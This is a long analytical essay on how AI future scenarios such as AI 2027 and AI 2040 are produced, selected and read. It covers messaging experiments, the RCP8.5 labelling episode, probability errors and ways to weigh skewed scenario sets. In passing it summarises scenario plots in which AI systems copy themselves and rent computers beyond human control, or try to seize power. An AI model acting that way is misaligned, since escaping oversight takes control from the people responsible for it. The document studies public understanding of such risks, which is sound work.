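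In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

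Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. The researchers think poor intuition about exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to many readers, although they didn't test the scenario itself.

The researchers are campaigners who take extinction seriously and want messages that work, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But they tested single messages rather than stories, and they asked people to choose between themes. A message about extinction could be chosen less often than one about jobs and still persuade some people to act. The researchers also mention a frightening story that worked, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which helped turn the American public's attention to nuclear war. They attribute its success to memories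 of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, but this is hard to test.

Even a specific warning to the right people can fail. Price describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Six months earlier, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets had warned managers in a memo that a failure could kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first but overruled them when NASA officials objected, and seven people died. The managers already knew what could go wrong, so a more vivid account might not have changed their decision.

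A story can help people who are already willing to prepare, especially if they have the authority to act. There is much less evidence that it makes other people willing to prepare.

### Mistaking attention for probability

Climate scientists have shown how easily even experts can make this mistake. In 2011, researchers published four greenhouse gas pathways for climate modellers. Only the highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy, and it was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Modellers who wanted to show what would happen if governments did nothing therefore had only a near-worst case to use.

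One of the creators of the RCP8.5 warming scenario described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". That was accurate, but other scientists dropped "high-emission", and hundreds of papers went on to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", according to *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019). The creator later wished he had been clearer.

RCP8.5 was a reasonable scenario to use for some purposes, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation and shows risks that appear only at high temperatures. Some researchers also thought the scenario was realistic. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that it matched total past emissions to within 1%, and argued that it was the best fit to existing policies up to mid-century. But annual emissions had already stopped rising as fast as the scenario assumed.

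In April 2026, the scientists who design these pathways published a new set without such high emissions, which they now considered implausible. The next month, President Trump declared that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that the committee had made no such admission and doesn't produce the pathways. They report that the world is still heading for 2.5–3°C of warming, compared with about 4.3°C under RCP8.5.

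Trump would probably have attacked climate science anyway, but the misuse of RCP8.5 gave him a real mistake to exaggerate. The scenario became implausible partly because governments adopted climate policies and renewable energy got cheaper. People who write AI scenarios could face the same problem, since critics can call a warning a false alarm after it has led people to prevent a disaster.

A clearer label on RCP8.5 would have helped, but a moderate scenario without climate policy would probably have helped more, because modellers would have had an alternative. Similarly, readers who find only stories about AI causing extinction or utopia may treat one of them as the normal case, even if its authors say otherwise.

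### What the headlines experiments found

The best evidence on how ordinary readers react to extreme AI stories comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

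Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in subject rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

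The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" the disaster, so the rise could reflect a belief that AI would cause one or only that it could. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that readers mistake the attention a risk gets for its probability. Readers may also have learned something true from the headlines. Across the groups in the third experiment, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

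Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that existential stories distract people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. These are the effects of the existential headlines on ratings of those harms:

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
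| AI's ability to cause them | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The adjustment accounts for the number of effects tested. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. Its p-value is just above 0.05, and the larger third experiment found no such fall. The only clearly significant change is a rise in concern.

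*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support its view that one worry about AI tends to go with others. The study supports only the weaker claim that stories about existential risk don't consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the study can't show what years of such stories would do. Hoes kept to the weaker claim in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

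### Competition for policy and authors' time

A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but money and legislators' time spent on one are not available for the other. Critics say that extreme stories give extinction too large a share of these resources. Bareis and colleagues cite complaints that a California bill on catastrophic harm from the most advanced models steered American debate towards speculative threats. They want attention to move from the worst possible harm to how society uses AI now and who controls it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that extreme stories also narrow the choice of policies, because people who fear extinction tend to favour centralised control.

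In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) conclude that the claim that extreme risks distract from current harms is largely unsupported. They looked at what politicians had done. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from AI but signed several on current problems such as deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but anyone can check the examples.

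They do acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want companies to remove biased and abusive text from training data, while someone worried about a takeover might think this would do little good. We also can't tell from a handful of laws what politicians would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on both catastrophic risks and present harms. So far, the evidence that extreme stories have narrowed policy is weak.

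Competition for authors' time is easier to see. The five people who wrote *AI 2027* could not spend the same months writing about a different future. If the next team with enough time and money writes yet another takeover story, the first good story about an ordinary future will be delayed. Surveys of readers can't detect this, because the displaced stories haven't been written.

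## Attempts to widen the range of published futures

If teams with time and money keep writing takeover stories, others can pay for different ones, as several organisations have tried to do since 2022. Other organisations have varied the assumptions behind the stories, asked members of the public for stories, or written about the future they want.

Nearly all these efforts act on the first filter, the decision about whether a future is worth writing about. In the example of 1,000 futures, that filter favoured dramatic futures by a factor of 2. Removing that bias completely would cut the selection ratio from 10 to 5, and the dramatic share of what circulates from 71% to 56%. Because dramatic futures would still be the majority, these efforts also need to get the new stories read.

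### Paying and inviting other authors

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, offered on its *About Us* page $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast and $100 for finding an error. It named three existing texts that would have met the standard for scenarios, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *AI and Leviathan*. Judging by its title, the first describes a fast takeover, so an entry could win without departing from the usual plot.

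Kokotajlo later said that the offer drew about 15 entries, most of them poor, and the group doesn't appear to have published a list of winners. The pay was also modest, at $2,500 for work like *What 2026 looks like*, which took him about a month full-time. A scenario on the scale of *AI 2027* takes one person at least 30 months, so the same sum would come to at most about $83 a month.

Some readers wrote alternatives, usually by changing part of *AI 2027*, as Yitz did with his slower timeline. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off in mid-2026, when AI systems start renting computers and copying themselves without human control. By November there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. Around 70% exist to earn money, 20% wage cyberwar and 3% have destructive goals. The constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the world settles into two balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the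 solar system together. The scenario replaces American dominance with a balance of power, but China still steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and humanity still goes to space.

*Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* follows the race ending of *AI 2027* until early 2028. Shanzson expects at least one event to frighten the United States and other countries so badly that they almost ban advanced AI. The outcome differs from the race ending, but the scenario still has a dramatic turning point.

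*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* keeps the 2027 dates because changing too many assumptions at once would make it hard to tell which one mattered. This makes the comparison with the original more informative. But if everyone changes only one or two assumptions of the same famous text, there will be more scenarios, but they will all share most of its assumptions.

The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise is also limited by its starting point. The group has run it more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The AI is sometimes obedient and sometimes hostile, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a world war. But every game starts in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it, so most games end in superintelligence. The organisers start there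 because they think it is the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction.

The group also considered adding new endings to *AI 2027*. In a funding appeal on Manifund, it gave a 25–50% chance that it would work on them. It was especially keen on one with longer timelines, to show that the group wasn't confident AGI would arrive by 2027. The *AI 2027* website still describes only the original two endings.

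Contest organisers can ask for a different kind of future. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute ran a $100,000 worldbuilding contest that required entrants to describe 2045 as a hopeful world in which AGI had existed for at least five years. The rules also required an uneasy balance between the United States, the European Union and China, with India, Africa and South America rising. This brought in regions that later had only a marginal role in *AI 2027*. But the organisers had chosen the balance of power and the hopeful outcome, so the entries couldn't show what entrants expected.

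In another contest, the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*, judges looked for work that effectively conveyed the risks of superintelligence. Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, offered $10,000 in 2026 for imagined worlds in which AI "has gone right". Prizes like these can lead people to write more hopeful futures or more frightening ones. None of these three contests asked for a future in which AI goes partly right and partly wrong.

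### Varying the assumptions by design

The Centre for Future Generations didn't wait for other authors. In July 2025 it published five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems. Each has two endings:

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool | Freely available AI causes waves of cyberattacks |
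| Big AI | Digital workers drive economic growth | A few firms become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | AI improves slowly under international controls | A pause gives way to renewed competition |
| Arms Race | China invades Taiwan | Rival powers settle into a long standoff |
| Takeoff | AI systems try to take power | Many developers share the most advanced AI |

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the first draft of its scenarios assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Outside reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously, so the Centre added a standoff scenario. The strength of Chinese models such as DeepSeek then led the Centre to add a takeoff scenario in which no single developer dominates.

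However, some of the think tank's rules narrowed the set. One discarded every combination in which rivalry between the United States and China escalates but AI can't greatly speed up AI research. The think tank reasoned that governments probably wouldn't make AI a national security priority without such rapid progress. The nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations, and this rule alone removes 128 of them. It excludes a long, expensive contest over slowly improving technology, although governments have competed over such technology before.

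The authors also cut an initial list of 25 factors to the nine they varied. They treated job losses mainly as a result of how capable AI is, and a public backlash mainly as something that makes a treaty, or an end to building ever larger models, more likely. Both can appear in the stories, but the method doesn't produce two futures with the same AI, one where a country protects workers and one where it doesn't.

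The plateau scenario differs most from *AI 2027*. In the Centre for Future Generations' version, Europe uses the slowdown to catch up, and one European country's leading AI company nearly matches its American and Chinese rivals by the end of 2025. Talk of an arms race fades. But like *AI 2027*, the scenario has two endings that diverge at a single event, which here is one company's training run.

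Aaronson and Barak described five worlds without plots, dates or named countries. Two of them are "AI-Fizzle" and "Futurama". "AI-Dystopia" has the same technology as "Futurama", but it is used for surveillance and to enrich a small elite. In "Singularia", superhuman AI treats people kindly, and in "Paperclipalypse" it wipes them out.

Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical possibilities. Futures of AI can overlap, and Aaronson and Barak said they had concentrated on extreme cases. A reader asked for a world that changes quickly and dramatically, but in such a mixed way that people disagree about whether it has improved. Aaronson and Barak had partly anticipated this, since they thought some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future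 AI-Dystopia, but they didn't include a separate world for the mixed case.

They also gave a reason to study the middle worlds even if the extreme ones are likely. Ordinary regulation isn't very important if AI fizzles, is unnecessary in Singularia and could at best slightly delay Paperclipalypse, but it could make the difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. A moderate scenario can therefore be more useful to study than its stakes suggest. The argument is weaker if governments can agree on something much stronger than ordinary regulation, as *AI 2040* hopes.

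### Asking many people

Many people who would never spend months writing a scenario can write a page. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) paid residents of the European Union to write short stories about generative AI and the news five years in the future. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers through an online survey panel. To avoid a sample dominated by poorer countries, where the £11 fee was worth more, they divided EU countries into three income groups and recruited about equally from each.

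Participants wrote roughly 300 words, in English or their own language, with a setting, characters and a plot. The researchers disabled pasting to discourage chatbot use. They kept 119 stories after removing 20 that were off topic and another 17 that met at least two of four warning signs of AI writing, such as taking less than 20 minutes to write or getting a high score from detection software.

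The stories are much closer to daily life than the usual AI scenario. A worker named Marcos can't compete with AI, and people stop calling him with jobs. Adam finds that someone has used his drawing without permission. Hackers with links to former journalists take over a radio station. The scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues found everyday subjects like these missing.

The stories again varied with the writers' backgrounds. All three groups wrote about job losses, but only technology developers wrote about losing control of AI, and only news consumers wrote about harm to mental health. The sample was still narrow, since about 71% of the participants had a degree and 89% were white.

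These stories can't show whether the public expects AI to do the news more harm than good, because Kieslich and colleagues asked only for "risks or negative impacts". They also still favored futures that make good stories, since they required a plot and paid a £2 bonus for the best 10% of stories, judged partly on creativity. In a fairer test of expectations, people would choose a good, bad or mixed future and say how likely they think it is, and some could answer without writing a story.

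### Writing what should happen

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, is the largest of these efforts. The AI Futures Project worked mainly on it for a year. In the story, a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The US and Chinese governments agree to make all AI research public, which lets other countries check for cheating. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project also describes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are AI computers. Other countries therefore have more influence than in *AI 2027*, though the deal still depends on the US and China.

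Although the story has a slower takeoff, the average person's real wealth still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year, according to a footnote. Experts surveyed in 2026 gave only a one-in-ten chance that developing economies would be growing by 11% a year in 2050, even with very capable AI.

The politics are also hard to believe, according to Csaba Tóth, a reader who otherwise admired the detail. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, he argued that the plan assumes politicians will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by about 2028. He also asked why no government takes over the AI companies, which he thought would be popular with voters. This objection is fair if the story is read as a forecast, but weaker if it is read as a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as a wish list.

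The day after publication, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, called for rival plans in the same form. He suggested scenarios about an indefinite halt, strict regulation at home before any treaty, limits on each country's AI chips, and a joint international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He also wanted variants of his own group's plan. The critic Tom Davidson had warned that if the deal collapsed, the huge numbers of chips it left in the world could suddenly speed up AI research. Larsen proposed a version that limits the chips.

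Larsen's four main suggestions would add variety in policy, but all of them are responses to a dangerous race towards superintelligence. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wished the group had thought more about a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls or slows by itself. Larsen also invited predictive scenarios, so someone could answer his call with a scenario about that world, but his list doesn't include one.

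### What changed, and who read the results

Most of these efforts changed the ending. They were less consistent about the other features that make *AI 2027* distinctive:

| Effort | Ending | Takeoff | Countries | Decisive moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Two balanced blocs expand into space | Fast | Mainly US and China | A series of crises |
| 2022 worldbuilding contest | Hopeful, by rule | AGI by 2040, by rule | Several powers | Up to the entrant |
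| CFG's Plateau | Useful tools or repeated cyberattacks | None | Europe gains ground | One training run |
| Aaronson and Barak's five worlds | From a fizzle to extinction | Varies | None | Mostly none |
| News stories by EU residents | Personal and social harms | None | Writers' own countries | Varies |
| *AI 2040* | Widely shared superintelligence | Slowed by treaty | US and China lead | The 2029 deal |

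None of the efforts in the table is known to have produced a long, detailed story that combines slow change, other countries in leading roles and no single turning point. The plateau scenario comes closest. The efforts that departed most from the usual plot produced either worlds without a plot or stories about a page long.

It is hard to say whether the new futures passed the third filter, because there are few figures on readership. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors within weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox, presenting a podcast episode about the new plan, said millions had read *AI 2027*. No comparable figure is available for *AI 2040*. Its launch post has 200 likes, and Larsen's call for rival plans has 60. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 thought many people who ought to read *AI 2040* would not because of its length, and wrote a short version for them. Aaronson and Barak's post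 drew 147 comments, but comments are a poor guide to the number of readers.

Publicising a rival scenario may help it more than awarding it a prize. The *AI 2027* team discussed Yitz's timeline in its round-up of reactions, and later published the story of competing AIs on its blog. Both authors reached readers they would have struggled to find alone. Other well-known writers could do this with little effort, though they may prefer to promote scenarios close to their own.

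### Can variety mislead?

A set of scenarios chosen for variety can make an unlikely future look plausible. The Centre for Future Generations gives its five scenarios equal space, as the OECD did with its four, so a reader who takes the five as equally likely will give the plateau scenario a 20% chance, regardless of the evidence. The scenarios also remain online as they become outdated. Their authors stopped updating them in April 2025, and AI has since kept improving through the period in which they imagined it levelling off.

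The usual reply is that leaving a future out also misleads people. Suppose a naive reader treats every published scenario as equally likely. This reader gives a plateau scenario a 20% chance if it is one of five, and no chance if it is left out. Including it brings the reader closer to the informed estimate only if that estimate is above 10%, the midpoint between 0 and 20%. Including it would help if informed people put the chance at 30%, but not if they put it at 5%.

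A planner may still want to read about a future with a 5% chance of happening, because they can test a policy against it without expecting it to happen. The objection is much stronger for general readers, who may have no policy to test and come away only with an impression of what is likely.

Publishing probabilities beside the stories would help both groups. The Foresight Institute did something close to this for its two scenarios for 2035, one about AI that remains a tool and the other about decentralised development with an emphasis on defensive technology. According to *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the institute presented the scenarios as starting points for criticism, offered $5,000 in prizes for comments, and worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about key milestones in each. Unlike a finished story, forecasts can be revised as events unfold. The probability of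 an essential milestone is also an upper limit on the probability of the whole scenario, so if forecasters give the milestone 3%, the scenario can be at most 3% likely by their estimate.

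## How to read scenarios when the set is skewed

A whole scenario can't be more likely than any one of the events in it, but people often judge it to be. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The analysts gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The same thing happened with other events, and with 245 Canadian students:

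| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | The same, and an invasion of Poland: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | The same, and a dramatic rise in oil prices: 0.36% |
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |

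Each analyst saw only one version, so the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a danger that the first had overlooked. In that case, the mistake was the first group's low estimate. But people make the same error even when they see both versions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman, who published these studies in 1983, described an outspoken woman named Linda who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist, and 85% chose the second.

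A causal link makes the error more common. In another question, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. AI scenarios consist largely of causal links, with each event helping to explain the next. People do better when they count cases instead of estimating probabilities, so it can help to ask how many of 1,000 possible futures contain all the events in a story.

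Just imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other students did. Explaining how the victory came about made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their forecasts of the team's record.

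Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, found that readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs that fitted it better and noticed fewer false notes in it. In most of their experiments, the story was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a young girl to death in a shopping mall. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. In the last experiment, with 258 people, some readers got instructions that reduced their absorption, and their beliefs then fitted the story less well. This suggests that the link doesn't exist only because people who already agree with a story get more absorbed in it.

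Citrini's label on its essay, "a scenario, not a prediction", may therefore have protected readers less than intended. Stopping to check the scenario's steps should help more. It is less clear how long a story's effect on readers lasts. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing later research, write only that stories change people "at least temporarily".

### Do AI scenarios change readers' minds?

Texts about AI have had smaller and less consistent effects. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts rated nine statements about AI safety, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 of the 111 experts got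 past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A much larger survey also found little effect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang questioned 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Some read that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2026, and others were given later dates. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one.

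A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had more effect. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that AI threatens human extinction, and a physicist then gave counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 audience members before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of power, if AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The survey had no comparison group, and Soares presented an argument, not a story.

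Stories about readers' own lives may make a possible future feel closer than stories about strangers do. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some people wrote, with an AI's help, about how a possible future would affect them personally, while others read an expert-written story on the same issue. One experiment covered cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). The writers felt the issue was closer to their own lives than the readers did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, so the average writer felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the readers. Their support for related policies rose less reliably, by 0.16 and 0.54 standard deviations. Participants were not asked to estimate any probabilities in either experiment.

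A story can also change expectations in a direction its plot wouldn't suggest. In a pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation on AI between the United States and China over the next century. About half of them first had to imagine being the American president and decide whether to bomb China over an AI breakthrough. That group gave each kind of cooperation a chance five to nine percentage points higher than the others did. For example, they put the chance of mutual laboratory inspections at 28%, compared with 23% in the other group. The sample was tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that stories about conflict make people expect conflict.

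Nobody appears to have tested how much a full-length scenario such as *AI 2027* changes the probability readers give to its ending. Newcomers probably have the most reason to be careful. Their views shifted the most at Harvard, and the personal stories about science funding had larger effects on people who knew little about the subject.

### Running the selection model backwards

Even readers who aren't swayed by any single story can draw the wrong conclusion from the whole set. In the worked example of 1,000 futures, 71% of the circulating scenarios were dramatic, or 2.5 for each non-dramatic one. The filters had multiplied the original odds by the selection ratio, so readers can recover the original odds by dividing 2.5 by that ratio. If the ratio is 10, the original odds were 0.25, which means that people expected 20% of futures to be dramatic. If the ratio is 2, the odds were 1.25, or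 56%.

| Selection ratio | Odds after dividing | Dramatic share people expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filtering) | 2.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.125 | 11% |

Nobody has measured the ratio for AI scenarios, so the same collection of texts is compatible with every row of the table. Counting the scenarios more carefully would hardly help. In a random sample of 100 independent scenarios, the 71% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the ratio were known to be 10, that margin would put the expected share between 14% and 29%, much narrower than the table's range of 11% to 71%.

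Working out the ratio first requires knowing what share of futures people expect to be dramatic, and anyone who knows that has no need to count scenarios. Even a perfect calculation would only show what authors and people like them expect, and they may be wrong.

The model is more useful for deciding how much to learn from the next scenario. Suppose a reader thinks informed people are equally likely to give dramatic futures a 20% chance or a 50% chance. With a ratio of 10, dramatic scenarios would make up 71% of circulation in the first case and 91% in the second. Another dramatic scenario is only slightly more likely in the second case, so it should raise the reader's confidence in the 50% figure only from 50% to 56%. An undramatic scenario is about three times as likely in the first case (29% against 9%), so it should raise the reader's confidence in the 20% figure from 50% to 76%.

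A tenth takeover story is thus weak evidence of what people expect, while a dull scenario that found an audience anyway is fairly strong evidence. This holds only if the dull scenario had to pass the usual filters. A think tank that commissions one for variety would publish it whatever people expected.

### Reading one passage of AI 2027

Since counting scenarios reveals so little, readers can usually learn more by examining one closely. This procedure has five steps:

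1. Separate what the authors predict from what they think would follow if something else happened.
2. Find the step that carries the conclusion.
3. Count the independent sources for that step.
4. Look up a probability from forecasters.
5. Write the branch that the authors left out.

It also helps to write down a probability before reading the story, because imagining the events may change it.

A short passage in *AI 2027* makes a good test. A box at the end of the chapter on late 2026 explains why the forecast is less certain about later events. It says that over the course of 2027, AI goes from mostly doing the job of an OpenBrain research engineer to "eclipsing all humans at all tasks".

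That sentence combines a date with a duration. The date is a prediction, and the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their medians were later. The duration is a claim that once AI can do most of a research engineer's job, it will need about another year to surpass everyone at everything. The authors call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could be five times faster or slower, which would mean anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Someone who doesn't expect AI to do most of a research engineer's job until 2032 can still accept the duration. Someone who sees a 40% chance of AI reaching that stage by January 2027, and a 50% chance that the rest then takes a year or less, should give the passage as written a 20% chance.

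A reader can find the step a scenario's conclusion depends on by removing events one at a time. In AI 2027, the AI would improve just as fast without the stock-market boom or the protest in Washington, but more slowly if AI didn't speed up AI research. The scenario gives this speedup as the reason for its higher projections for 2027.

In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. Better algorithms are only about half of AI progress, so the overall pace roughly doubles, and at that pace the company would fit two years of ordinary progress into 2027. But AI 2027 estimates that human researchers would need more than a century to get from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence. The fast transition to superintelligence therefore depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, as it does in the story, where the multiplier reaches 50 by September.

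Several well-known texts include this growing speed-up, but they aren't all separate sources. One group wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* and published the story of competing AIs. Its revised forecasts of November 2026 rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR is a separate source because it had access to the company's internal data. Google DeepMind is another, and it reported no significant acceleration. The sources are therefore one group's forecast and two measurements with different results. Both measurements concern whether AI has begun to speed up research, not whether the speed-up can reach 50-fold.

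Forecasts exist for the end point of the passage. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Sarma and colleagues found that in early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The 10% estimate is three years old, and many informed people would now give a higher one, but it is a better starting point than the impression left by a vivid story. Readers should also check that the forecast and the passage describe the same event. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

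A conditional forecast would be better still. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investments or diplomatic choices. For this passage, a good question is how likely AI would be to surpass everyone within a year if it had already tripled the speed of research on algorithms.

The omitted branch can start from a detail in the next chapter. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its "research taste", which includes judging which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Perhaps its taste hardly improves. By summer Agent-2 is proposing thousands of competent experiments a day, most of them pointless, and the company has enough chips to run only a few dozen. Its best scientists spend their mornings rejecting proposals. The multiplier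 rises slowly from 3 to 4 and stays there, DeepCent catches up in the autumn, and OpenBrain ends the year with an AI that programs brilliantly but still needs people to direct its research.

A reader who finds this branch about as believable as the original has a good reason not to treat the original as the default. Readers can also specify in advance what evidence would distinguish the two. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects without help. Here the trigger could be a test in which AI systems and senior scientists choose experiments from the same list, and researchers compare the results.

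### Does considering alternatives help?

Psychologists had already found that people judge better when they consider the opposite of the outcome in front of them. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reported three experiments in which people explained hypothetical outcomes. It concluded that considering any plausible alternative has this effect, because people who consider one go on to imagine others. A reader of the race ending could therefore benefit as much from imagining a treaty, a disappointing model or a war over Taiwan as from imagining a utopia.

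The alternative has to be plausible. In six other experiments, adding implausible alternatives often made the main outcome seem more likely, apparently because that outcome looked strong by comparison. The effect appeared in bets and verbal ratings, but not in numerical probabilities. Someone who answers *AI 2027* with an implausible story may end up more convinced by *AI 2027*.

The alternative should also come to mind easily. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman) reports that the method works if people find alternatives easy to produce, and that the benefit can carry over to unrelated judgements. Asking for too many can backfire, so one good alternative is probably better than ten laboured ones. In another experiment, people who had to list many reasons for an alternative outcome rated the original outcome as more likely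 than did people who listed only a few.

An argument can change people's minds without improving their judgement. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal set of polls that illustrates this. In the first poll, 40 people read an argument that AI is dangerous, with counterarguments listed underneath. Afterwards 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and only seven raised it, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. People found a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, about as compelling as the real ones. Some people may have responded more to the presence of an argument or counterargument than to its quality.

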